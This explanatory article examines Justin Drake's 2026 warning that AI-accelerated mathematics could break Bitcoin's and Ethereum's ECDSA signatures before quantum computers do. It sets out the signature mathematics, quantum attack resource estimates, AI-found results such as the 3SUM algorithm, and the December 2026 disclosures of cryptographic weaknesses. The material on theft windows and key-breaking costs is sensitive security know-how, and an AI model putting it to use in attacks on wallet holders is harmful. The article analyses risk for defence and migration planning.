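# Justin Drake's AI warning and the post-quantum migration of Bitcoin and Ethereum

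## How Bitcoin and Ethereum use elliptic-curve signatures, and the quantum threat to them

Bitcoin and Ethereum are the two largest cryptocurrencies. Each runs on a blockchain, a public ledger with matching copies on thousands of computers called nodes, and no bank backs either currency. A node accepts a payment if it carries a valid digital signature, a pair of numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Most payments on both networks use the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm (ECDSA) with the same curve, secp256k1.

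ECDSA is secure only as long as one mathematical problem stays too hard to solve. Cryptographers have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer would solve it, and for years the debate over when to replace ECDSA was mostly about when such a machine would exist. On 7 October 2026, Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, warned that AI-driven mathematics might break the signatures before quantum computers do, in the worst case within months. His post drew millions of views, according to *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake* (Wise, 2026).

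### Keys, signatures and addresses

A private key is a random whole number, d, somewhere between 1 and roughly 2²⁵⁶. The matching public key is a point, Q, on the curve, and a single relation ties the two together:

Q = dG

Here G is a fixed point on the curve secp256k1 that everyone uses. The curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + 7, where all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by the prime 2²⁵⁶ − 2³² − 977. A geometric rule "adds" two points on the curve to give a third, and dG means d copies of G added together. The curve has n points, where n is another prime just below 2²⁵⁶.

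Computing Q from d is quick. A computer doubles G repeatedly to get 2G, 4G, 8G and so on, then adds the terms it needs, which takes at most about five hundred operations. Computing d from Q is the discrete logarithm problem. *SEC 2*, in which the industry standards group SECG lists secp256k1 and its sister curves, says that solving this problem for a curve of this size is believed to take about 2¹²⁸ operations on ordinary computers. That is how many the best general attack in the public literature needs. At a billion billion operations a second, it would take around ten trillion years. The estimate rests on a hardness assumption, which is an unproved belief that nobody can solve the problem in feasible time.

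Signing also needs a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Computing the fingerprint is easy, and nobody knows a practical way to run a good hash function backwards. SECG's *SEC 1*, the companion document that specifies ECDSA, sets out the procedure. The signer hashes the message to get a number e, picks a fresh random number k, and computes the point R = kG. The first half of the signature, r, is the x-coordinate of R, reduced modulo n. The second half is

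s = k⁻¹(e + rd) mod n

Anyone who has the message, the signature (r, s) and the public key Q can now check it. The verifier computes u₁ = es⁻¹ and u₂ = rs⁻¹, both modulo n, then the point u₁G + u₂Q, and accepts the signature if the x-coordinate of that point, modulo n, equals r. A line of algebra shows why this works. Rearranging the signing equation gives k = u₁ + u₂d modulo n, and since Q = dG,

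u₁G + u₂Q = (u₁ + u₂d)G = kG = R

So the verifier arrives at the signer's point R without ever learning d or k.

The same algebra shows why d must stay secret. It is the only input to the signing equation that an outsider lacks, because the signer chooses both the message and k. Someone who has worked out d from Q can write a new transaction, choose a new k and produce a signature that passes the check exactly as the owner's would. Nodes cannot tell the forged signature from a real one, and neither network has a central authority that can reverse the transaction.

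Besides ECDSA, Bitcoin has supported Schnorr signatures on the same curve since its 2021 Taproot upgrade, and the computers that run Ethereum's consensus use BLS signatures on a different curve. The security of both schemes also depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute.

An address is the string a person shares to receive money. In the most common formats, it encodes a hash of the public key, so the key stays hidden until its owner first spends. Some Bitcoin formats put the key itself on the ledger, so an attacker could target those coins without time pressure.

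### One payment from start to finish

Suppose Alice owes Bob 0.1 bitcoin. Bob's wallet, a program on his phone, picks a random d, computes Q = dG, hashes Q and displays the resulting address. Bitcoin has no accounts, so Alice's money is a set of outputs of earlier transactions, each locked to the hash of one of her public keys. Her wallet finds an output worth 0.3 bitcoin and writes a transaction that spends it and creates two new ones: 0.1 bitcoin locked to Bob's address, and the change, less a fee, locked to a new address of Alice's. The wallet signs the transaction with the private key for the old output and attaches the signature and the public key.

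The wallet broadcasts the transaction, which joins a public queue called the mempool. Every node that receives it hashes the attached public key, compares the result with the hash on the ledger, and checks the signature with the verifying equation. Miners compete to add the next block, a batch of waiting transactions, by searching for a number that brings the block's hash below a set threshold. Across the network, one succeeds about every ten minutes. The winner publishes the block, the nodes check it, and miners add more blocks after it. Once there are a few of these, people treat the payment as final. Bob now owns the 0.1 bitcoin, which means he knows the private key that can spend it.

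For those ten minutes or so, Alice's public key Q was visible but her payment was still unconfirmed. An attacker who could compute her private key d from Q fast enough could have signed a competing transaction sending the same coins elsewhere, and offered miners a higher fee to include it first.

Unlike Bitcoin, Ethereum keeps accounts, each with a running balance and an address derived from the public key. A payment does not need to include the key, because nodes can recover it from the signature using a formula in SECG's standard, Q = r⁻¹(sR − eG). An account's first outgoing payment therefore reveals its public key permanently, and the owner of an ordinary account cannot change the key without abandoning the account. Validators, who put up their own ether (Ethereum's currency) as collateral, produce a new block every 12 seconds.

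### What a quantum computer would change

Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm solves the discrete logarithm problem efficiently, but it runs only on a quantum computer. The best general classical attack takes twice as much work for every two bits added to the key, whereas Shor's algorithm takes only about 64 times as much work for a key four times as long. Longer keys are a poor defence against it, so cryptographers who worry about quantum computers want to replace the mathematics altogether.

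Hash functions are far less vulnerable to quantum computers. The best-known quantum method against them, Grover's algorithm, offers a much smaller speed-up, and the overhead of error correction cancels nearly all of it. The fullest treatment of both points is *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, by Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, a paper from Google's quantum computing group that appeared on 30 March 2026. Its nine authors include Drake and the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh. They found that even under hardware assumptions they call fantastical, a quantum miner would try 0.25 trillion hashes a second, compared with 110 trillion for a popular mining device. They concluded that quantum computers threaten Bitcoin's signatures but that its mining is safe for decades.

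Their main result was a new estimate of the quantum computer an attacker would need. Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make frequent errors, so engineers have to combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. Babbush and colleagues designed two circuits for breaking a secp256k1 key, one with at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates (the elementary operations that set the running time), and the other with at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. On superconducting hardware, either circuit would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly twenty times fewer than the earlier estimate they compared it with, and would take 18 to 23 minutes to run. Half of that work does not depend on the victim's key, so an attacker could do it in advance and finish 9 to 12 minutes after a public key appears.

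A nine-minute attack would sometimes finish before the next Bitcoin block, which takes ten minutes to arrive on average. Gaps between blocks follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that no block arrives within nine minutes is e^(−9/10), or about 41%. This is the paper's estimate of how often a theft in mid-payment would succeed, assuming that the network is uncongested and the attacker always outbids the victim. For Litecoin, a Bitcoin offshoot that averages a block every two and a half minutes, the same calculation gives less than 3%. Ethereum's 12-second blocks would probably prevent early quantum computers from carrying out this kind of attack, but they wouldn't protect keys that are already exposed. By the paper's estimate, a fast quantum computer would crack the keys of the thousand richest Ethereum accounts in under nine days.

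How solid are these numbers? The authors withheld the circuits, on the ground that a detailed blueprint could help attackers. In their place they published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic certificate that a secret object has a stated property, here that their circuit for adding points on secp256k1 has the claimed size and gives right answers on random test inputs. In mid-April Babbush and colleagues had to patch a software bug that had made it possible to fake such a proof. The more persuasive check came from outsiders, who reproduced and improved the secret circuits within two months, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). By July a Chinese team had brought the count down to 835 logical qubits, as *ECC Attack Circuit Drops to 835 Logical Qubits* (2026) reported. (A low qubit count alone can mislead. One earlier design needed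 only 1,100, but more than 100 billion gates.)

The hardware half of the estimate is less certain because it assumes an error rate of one in a thousand and a chip design that works at a scale nobody has built. Google's best processor, Willow, has 105 physical qubits, according to Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*.

### The case for migration before October 2026

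Other hardware might break these keys with far fewer qubits. On the same day as the Google paper, Oratomic published an estimate that a neutral-atom machine would need about 10,000 qubits to break P-256, a curve of the same size as secp256k1 that is common on the internet. In September 2026, *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included IonQ researchers, put the figure for trapped ions at 20,000. These machines are much slower, so an attacker who needs 26 days per key could target keys that have been on the ledger for years, but not payments in the mempool.

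Forecasts of Q-day, the day a quantum computer can break the public-key cryptography now in common use, moved earlier in response. Cloudflare (2026), whose network carries a large share of web traffic, wrote in April that the two March results had moved Q-day well ahead of the usual forecasts of 2035 or later. It aims for full post-quantum security by 2029, with intermediate steps in 2026, 2027 and 2028. Google had already moved its migration date to 2029. A US executive order sets a 2030 deadline, according to Cloudflare's *Support for modern cryptographic algorithms in Workers*.

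Replacements existed by then. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its first three finished standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. ML-KEM is for agreeing on encryption keys. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are signature schemes; ML-DSA is built on lattices (high-dimensional grids of points) and SLH-DSA on hash functions alone. Both produce signatures many times larger than ECDSA's, which is a drawback on a ledger that every node has to store.

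Cloudflare can switch its own servers over when it is ready, but a blockchain has to change rules that thousands of independent operators enforce. A soft fork, such as Taproot, makes the rules stricter, so nodes that never upgraded still accept blocks that follow the new rules. A hard fork permits something the old rules forbid, so everyone has to upgrade. If a large group refuses, the chain can split into two currencies, as happened when Bitcoin Cash left Bitcoin in 2017. Neither kind of fork moves existing coins to a new type of key. In most designs the owners have to do that themselves, one transaction at a time, and owners who have died or lost their keys never will.

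The case for starting early did not depend on Q-day being near. If the migration takes years and the date of Q-day is uncertain by years, waiting for certainty means finishing late. Babbush and colleagues urged all vulnerable cryptocurrency communities to begin migrating without delay. Bitcoin's and Ethereum's developers were discussing plans with very different schedules.

### Breaks that need a machine and breaks that need only an idea

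All of these timetables assume that the attacker needs a quantum computer. Such a machine takes years to build, fairly few companies and states are trying, and outsiders can follow qubit counts, error rates and published estimates. *Brace for impact* (Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo, 2025) sets out a series of practice problems on Bitcoin's type of curve, from 6 bits up to the full 256, so that people can track quantum computers' progress.

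Babbush and colleagues doubted that the ladder of key sizes would give useful warning, because a design that has overcome its scaling problems might go from 32 bits to 256 very quickly. Like Cloudflare, they expected laboratories to publish less as they got closer to a working machine. They also thought it conceivable that the first sign of one would be thefts on a blockchain. Still, the first machines would be scarce and expensive, so their owners would have to choose their targets.

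A classical attack, which runs on ordinary computers, has none of these constraints. It needs a new algorithm, but data centres already have the hardware. Tracking qubit counts would not help anyone predict it. Once the method leaked, anyone could copy it, so the period in which only a few actors could steal might be very short. The damage would depend on the attack's speed. A method that took a month per key would endanger only public keys that were already exposed, while one that took a few seconds would also endanger every payment in the mempool, on both Bitcoin and Ethereum.

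Progress on classical attacks can also be partial, and much of it has no practical effect. In the autumn of 2026, several papers claimed classical algorithms for the discrete logarithm problem whose required computation grows more slowly with key length than that of older methods. Social media posts announced that ECDSA had been broken. The Japanese security engineer Satoru Kanno examined one of the papers in 菅野, *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA is broken?"), and concluded on 30 November 2026 that there was no reason to lower the estimate of about 2¹²⁸ steps for P-256. At the key lengths in use, the new algorithm would require far more computation than the old attack. Kanno did not rule out that some variant would do better.

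## Drake's argument that AI could break the signatures before quantum computers

Drake posted his warning on X on 7 October 2026, the day after OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results that one of its models had found. He wrote that it was "reasonable to brace for the possibility that ECDSA breaks before qday", and that this could happen "in the worst case in months not years". According to Stone's *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (2026), Drake meant that someone could recover a private key in about a week on existing hardware, such as a large cluster of graphics processors. At that speed, only public keys that are already exposed would be at risk.

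Drake's sentence contains two deadlines. One is Q-day, which he had earlier put at 10% likely by 2030 and 50% likely by 2032, according to the crypto newsletter Bankless. On those odds, a classical break in 2029, about three years away, would very probably still come "before qday". The other deadline, "months", applies only to the worst case, and he gives no probability for it there, so someone could agree with the whole sentence and still think a break within the next year very unlikely.

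Some of the coverage lost the distinction between a worst case and a prediction. Wise described the post as a prediction that AI will break elliptic curves within months, and wrote that Drake saw the breakthrough as essentially inevitable. Edison's *AI Could Break Bitcoin in Months. Cryptographers Are Taking the Threat Seriously* kept "could" in the headline but left out that this was Drake's worst case. If nothing had happened by the end of 2027, that would disprove a prediction of a break within months but not a worst case, so Drake's actual claim is easier to defend than the headlines and also much harder to test.

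The argument behind it has four steps:

1. AI is overturning mathematical beliefs that experts have held for decades.
2. The security of elliptic curves is a belief of this kind and not a theorem.
3. Elliptic curves have more algebraic structure than hash functions, which gives a new idea more to work with.
4. A classical break of ECDSA is therefore possible soon.

### What AI had done to mathematical beliefs

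OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers, sorted into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI also supplied versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

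The low cost matters for Drake's timing because, if such a model can find an idea for breaking elliptic curves, it might do so in an afternoon of computing rather than a decade of a researcher's work.

In *The Mathocalypse*, however, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) picked out the results he cared about most, and several of them confirmed what experts already thought. The model proved that randomness adds no power to a computer with very little memory, which Aaronson says was never in serious doubt. It also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, on which experts had been divided. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to approximate even slightly better than standard methods do.

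Other results went against expectations. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any quantum operation quickly if it could consult the right table of answers. The model proved that it could, though most people in the field had expected the opposite. The model also found a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps, a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. Aaronson roughly estimates that the new method replaces log n with log n to the power 0.9999999999999. For any number that fits in a computer's memory, this reduces the number of steps by less than one part in a trillion.

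A 2016 blog post gives a fairer test of expert judgement, because its author chose the examples long before anyone knew the answers. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow explained that computer scientists rely on assumptions because they lack the tools to prove that most hard-looking problems are hard. He named three assumptions that he considered strong enough to doubt, though he did not expect anyone to disprove them soon. One, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true, and another, the strong exponential-time hypothesis, turned out to be false.

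That refutation came about three weeks after Drake's post. The basic exponential-time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula built from three-variable clauses. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is a constant above zero. An OpenAI paper gave an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that, which refutes the strong version too. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (28 October 2026) that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to consider the hypothesis "toast".

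In November, AI produced results in the other direction. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) described a proof that multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^(9/4) steps and no fewer. Aaronson had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that the true exponent was 2. They were wrong too, but they had underestimated the problem's difficulty.

So AI has made long-held expert opinion look less reliable, as this step of Drake's argument requires, but it has not shown that problems thought to be hard are generally easy.

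### The 3SUM example

The closest parallel to a broken hardness assumption came on 5 October, two days before the warning. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted two hypotheses that other researchers had built a large body of theory on.

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list, then takes each number in turn and scans the rest once from both ends for a pair that cancels it, in about n² steps overall. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook methods take about n³ steps. Decades of work had sped both up only slightly, without lowering either exponent. Researchers came to assume that nobody could lower them, and used that assumption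 to argue that dozens of other problems were hard too.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found an algorithm that lowers both exponents, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it. The new running times are n^1.9992 for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. Claude also checked the paper's main results in Lean.

Researchers had already shown how to convert 3SUM and APSP into a question about triangles in a sparse network, and they took this as evidence that the triangle question was hard. The conversion also means that a fast method for the triangle question gives a faster method for 3SUM and APSP. Claude's algorithm is such a method for networks in which one of three groups of points is much smaller than the other two, which is how the hypotheses were disproved. The algorithm multiplies two long, thin grids of numbers with a recursive method that Don Coppersmith published in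 1982, skipping every branch of the recursion that leads only to unneeded entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success.

The main ingredients were therefore more than forty years old, and experts had come close. This part of the story supports Drake's argument, because the long failure of capable people was weaker evidence of the problem's difficulty than it had seemed.

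The size of the improvement doesn't help him. Take a list of n = 2⁴⁰ numbers, about a trillion. The old method needs around 2⁸⁰ steps. Lowering the exponent by 0.0008 divides that by

n^0.0008 = 2^(40 × 0.0008) = 2^0.032 ≈ 1.022

which is a saving of about 2%. To halve the running time, the list would need 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers, and the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Even the 2% assumes that a step of the new algorithm costs no more than a step of the old one. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the hidden constants as "enormous" and the algorithms as "potentially impractical in their current form", though they expect that the exponents can still come down.

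A hypothesis of this sort describes what happens as n grows without limit, so even a tiny improvement refutes it. A cryptographer, however, cares about the resources needed to solve the problem at one particular size. The discrete-logarithm algorithms that circulated in the autumn of 2026 illustrate this difference, since Kanno found them slower than the old attack at real key lengths.

At least one result in OpenAI's release was a larger advance. Aaronson's list includes an efficient method for estimating how many ways all the points of a network can be paired so that each pair is directly connected. The best earlier methods for general networks took impractically long on large inputs. No cryptocurrency depends on that problem, but the result shows that AI can sometimes find large improvements as well as negligible ones.

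### Why the security of elliptic curves is a belief

Drake is right that the discrete logarithm problem is assumed, not proven, to be hard on every elliptic curve. Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985, and it is considered secure because forty-one years of work have produced no fast general attack.

Gasarch assessed that kind of evidence in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), where he published two-year-old notes that the autumn's results had made out of date. He compared the reasons for believing two hypotheses about hardness. One is that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. People have failed to find fast algorithms for such problems, but Gasarch was more impressed by the theorem that a fast algorithm for one of the hardest of them, such as 3-SAT, would give fast algorithms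 for all of them. For the other, the 3SUM hypothesis, he had the long failure but no theorem of comparable reach, only 15 or 20 problems equivalent to 3SUM in difficulty. He still believed that the hypothesis was true.

The discrete logarithm problem belongs with 3SUM in this comparison. Nobody has shown that solving it would solve every problem in NP, and most complexity theorists think it would not. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not settle whether ECDSA is secure.

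The one relevant theorem dates from 1997, when Victor Shoup proved that any method that only adds and compares points, and otherwise treats them as meaningless labels, needs about √n steps to find a private key on a curve with n points. For secp256k1, that is about 2¹²⁸ steps. A faster attack has to exploit how the points are written down or how the curve is built.

Researchers had proved a similar bound for 3SUM, showing that algorithms limited to testing simple combinations of three input numbers at a time need about n² steps. Claude's algorithm got past that bound because it isn't limited to such tests. It scrambles the numbers with a hash, turns the problem into one about triangles, and counts the triangles by multiplying grids of numbers. Shoup's theorem is valuable because it rules out a whole class of attacks, but an attack outside that class could still work.

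### Whether more structure means more risk

A good hash function is designed to scramble its input so that no useful pattern survives. But elliptic-curve signatures work only if points on the curve add up in an orderly way, and Shor's quantum algorithm exploits this order. Drake listed several other structures that a classical attack might use, but he did not develop any of them into an attack.

This step has some historical support. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, which used maps between elliptic curves and was a candidate for a US post-quantum standard. Its basic design was eleven years old. Their attack relied on a theorem from 1997 and recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core. The break needed only an idea, and AI had no part in it. However, the attack depended on extra information in SIKE's public keys that ECDSA public keys do not contain.

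Structure can also be nearly harmless. The equation of secp256k1, y² = x³ + 7, gives the curve a symmetry that most curves lack. If you multiply the x-coordinate of a point on the curve by a number whose cube is 1, the result is still on the curve. Cryptographers have known since the late 1990s that this symmetry speeds up the best general attack by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, but nobody has publicly found a way to get more out of it.

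Alman and Vassilevska Williams discuss a subtler warning sign. Long before the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses were refuted, researchers knew fast ways to solve both problems in idealised models more powerful than an ordinary computer. They knew none for 3-SAT and its relatives, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams took as a signal that refuting the hypotheses about those problems might require other techniques. By this test, elliptic curves look more vulnerable than hash functions, since Shor's algorithm is a fast solution in a more powerful model. The test would have correctly singled out 3SUM, but it would have given false reassurance about 3-SAT, since the exponential-time hypothesis was refuted within the month.

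So the comparison with hash functions is a reasonable guide to which kind of cryptography to trust more, but it is little help in predicting whether or when elliptic-curve cryptography will be broken.

### How large an advance a break would require

At a billion billion operations a second, which is generous even for a very large cluster, an attacker could perform about 2⁷⁹ operations in the week allowed by Drake's definition of a break. The best known general attack needs about 2¹²⁸, so a new method would have to cut the work by a factor of 2⁴⁹, or roughly 560 trillion.

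The current attack on the discrete logarithm takes n^0.5 steps, where n is about 2²⁵⁶. An attack that finished in a week could take at most about n^0.31. If somebody lowered the discrete logarithm exponent by the same proportion as Claude lowered the one for 3SUM, it would fall from 0.5 to 0.4998. That would save an attacker about 3.5% of the steps, which is far too little to make a week-long attack possible.

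Progress can also come in larger steps. Between 2012 and 2014, a series of new ideas made discrete logarithms far easier to compute in certain special number systems. As a result, some specially structured curves that cryptographers had rated at the same 128-bit level as secp256k1 lost most of their security. Those ideas do not carry over to secp256k1, but they show that in at least one setting, a couple of years of human research could take the problem from safe to unsafe. Drake's worst case requires a similar breakthrough against secp256k1, which has resisted so far, with AI shortening the time.

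### What other researchers replied

Yehuda Lindell, the head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, said there was "no evidence whatsoever" that the mathematics behind elliptic curves had weakened, and called the alarm FUD (fear, uncertainty and doubt). According to Stone, Lindell argued that an AI that proves hard theorems has not shown that it can solve the particular problem on which ECDSA rests. Lucien Bourdon, an analyst at the hardware-wallet maker Trezor, said that no credible published research had undermined ECDSA and that Drake had not explained how AI would do so.

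Both were right about the public record in October, but it would probably have looked the same shortly before a break. On 4 October, for example, nobody could have pointed to published evidence that the 3SUM hypothesis was about to be refuted. Bourdon's point about the missing mechanism is stronger, because without a mechanism Drake's argument is about hard problems in general and includes nothing specific to secp256k1.

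Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, shared Drake's concern and thought that public-key cryptography more broadly might be lost. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, advised against scrambling to move funds but wrote, in the post that Wise reproduced, that people should "take the risks to cryptography from AI-accelerated math seriously". He also distinguished cryptography that is vulnerable to quantum computers from cryptography that is "potentially AI-vulnerable", a category largely absent from earlier migration plans.

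Much of this disagreement arises because Lindell looked at the discrete logarithm problem's long record of resisting attack, while Drake looked at what AI had done to other hard problems that week.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice matters. Laplace's rule of succession is a crude formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After 41 years without a general break, it gives a chance of 1 in 43, or about 2%, for the next year. If AI made it possible to do ten years of ordinary research in that year, the rule would give 10 in 52, or about 19%. Both numbers are probably too high, because the rule doesn't account for what mathematicians know about why the problem is hard, and the tenfold speed-up is only an assumption. But the ratio between them is informative. Somebody who thinks AI has greatly accelerated this kind of mathematics should be several times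 more worried than the historical record alone would suggest, but might still think a break in 2027 unlikely.

### Whether OpenAI's silence was suspicious

Drake found it suspicious that OpenAI's release contained no results on elliptic curves. The reasoning is that a model that could settle so many problems should also have settled something about curves, even something harmless, so perhaps OpenAI held it back.

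Drake had some reason to suspect that laboratories keep such things quiet. He and his co-authors on the Google paper had withheld their quantum circuits. Bankless also reported that Craig Gidney, a Google researcher, had admitted withholding an important optimisation of the quantum attack for a year, under pressure to keep quiet. The secret came out after the French researcher André Schrottenloher independently found the same trick and published it, which suggests that such advances may not stay hidden for long.

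How surprising the gap is depends on how many of the 4,000 problems concerned elliptic curves. If each of the 372 groups answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. At that rate, if ten problems were about elliptic curves, the model would have a (1 − 0.093)¹⁰, or about 38%, chance of failing on all ten, so a gap would be unremarkable. With thirty such problems, the chance would fall to about 5%, and the gap would be surprising.

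Even if the absence of curve results were odd, there could be an ordinary explanation. A cautious company might decide in advance to keep anything related to cryptography out of a public release, or never give its model those problems. The release would then look the same whether the model had found a devastating attack, a harmless theorem or nothing, so the absence would be evidence of the policy and would give almost no information about ECDSA. The absence is not reassuring either, because a responsible laboratory that had found a working attack would not have put it in a public repository.

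On 16 October, nine days after Drake's post, Anthropic described how Claude had solved the long-running mystery of how the US government's standard elliptic curves, including P-256, were generated in the late 1990s. According to Stone, Anthropic stated plainly that this was not a break or a new attack and that nobody needed to do anything. The work also did not concern secp256k1. Even so, Alexander Wissner-Gross, a co-host of the podcast *Moonshots*, took it as a sign that frontier models "can probably achieve astonishing inversion attacks against crypto systems".

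Records of failed attempts would have been more informative than either. OpenAI took a step toward this by publishing statistics with its October release on how many problems the model had attempted. If a laboratory reported that its best model had spent thousands of hours on the discrete logarithm problem without progress, people who trusted the report would have new evidence that the problem is hard. In October outsiders had only the gap to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic did not disclose until December that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

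## What was disclosed in December 2026 and whether it bears out the warning

On Wednesday 2 December 2026, eight weeks after Drake's post, the US government announced that American AI companies had found problems in cryptography in everyday use. Over the following days, Cloudflare's chief executive, British officials, the two laboratories and the Ethereum Foundation each said more. Of these, only the Foundation named an elliptic curve that people should stop trusting, and it was not secp256k1.

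### The US statements of 2 December

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA signed the main announcement. In the version on the NSA's website, they wrote that companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". They did not name the companies or the algorithms, or say how large the problem was. They assessed, in consultation with the companies, that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

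The same day, the NSA issued its own, more sharply worded notice. It advised everyone who owns, runs or supplies National Security Systems, the government's classified and military networks, to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency also called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two texts.

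The statements are compatible if read literally. The three agencies denied that the threat is both immediate and widespread, but it could still be immediate for a few targets, or widespread but further off. The audiences also differ. Classified networks hold secrets that must last for decades, and their most likely attackers are other states. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. Old signatures are not worth storing for that purpose, but an attacker can similarly wait to break a public key exposed on a blockchain.

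Some of the urgency had nothing to do with AI. Otto (2026) pointed out in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that these networks already faced a 1 January deadline. Still, Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

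The NSA came closest to addressing cryptocurrencies in the technical guidance attached to its notice. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the agency wanted operators to find and remove several methods, including some widely used in cryptocurrencies, website security and software signing. The NSA did not write that anyone had broken or weakened these methods. It has approved none of them for national security systems, so it had a reason to list them whatever the AI companies had found. It also suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet upgrade. A method's place on the list is therefore poor evidence that AI has found a flaw in it.

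Matishak and Martin also reported that the executive order President Trump signed in June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish migrating, but requires their most important systems to adopt post-quantum key agreement by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031. The NSA said in December that this schedule was too slow for the networks it is responsible for.

### What people with briefings added

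Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's call on the day it came out, though not all eight necessarily knew the details. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that his company had been briefed. He posted that the matter was serious and that people should assume it affected both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, according to a summary by the privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. RSA is an older public-key method whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

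Prince's remark is the strongest public statement about elliptic curves in general from someone who had been told something, and it covers ECDSA on secp256k1. But Prince was giving advice on what to assume. An executive might have given the same advice knowing only that the findings were serious, or knowing of a flaw in just one of the two families and having promised not to reveal which.

NIST posted a short statement late on 3 December. According to Soghoian, NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported, apparently the company's published papers on lattices and not the secret findings. NIST told organisations to speed up their migration aggressively and promised an earlier schedule for retiring the methods that quantum computers threaten, but it named no algorithm either.

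Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the US had briefed, gave the first public confirmation from another government. According to The Record's report that week, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, the agency said that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, and that it saw no immediate threat. Like the US, it named no algorithm. Britain's confirmation makes it much harder to dismiss the affair as marketing by AI companies or as a pretext for a migration that Washington already wanted.

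Others pushed back against the alarm. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, wrote that readers were making too much of the advisories, which he said described a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said on 3 December that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too wanted businesses to move quickly. That was accurate for the public record, but it was less reassuring than usual because the relevant evidence was secret that week.

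Academic cryptographers would normally settle such a question within days, but they stayed mostly silent. Soghoian believes that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they talk. Several outsiders published theories about the hidden findings. Neither the laboratories nor the agencies have confirmed any of these theories, which add nothing to what is known about Bitcoin's or Ethereum's signatures.

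### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

On 5 December the two laboratories confirmed that the government had been referring to their work. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The laboratories had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

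Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". Most security flaws are instead mistakes in a particular program, which a company can repair overnight while keeping the same algorithm. Weak mathematics affects everyone who uses the algorithm, however carefully they wrote their software, so the lasting remedy is to replace the algorithm. The two companies recommend NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. They also said that the findings were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers of 30 November, though many readers had confused the two.

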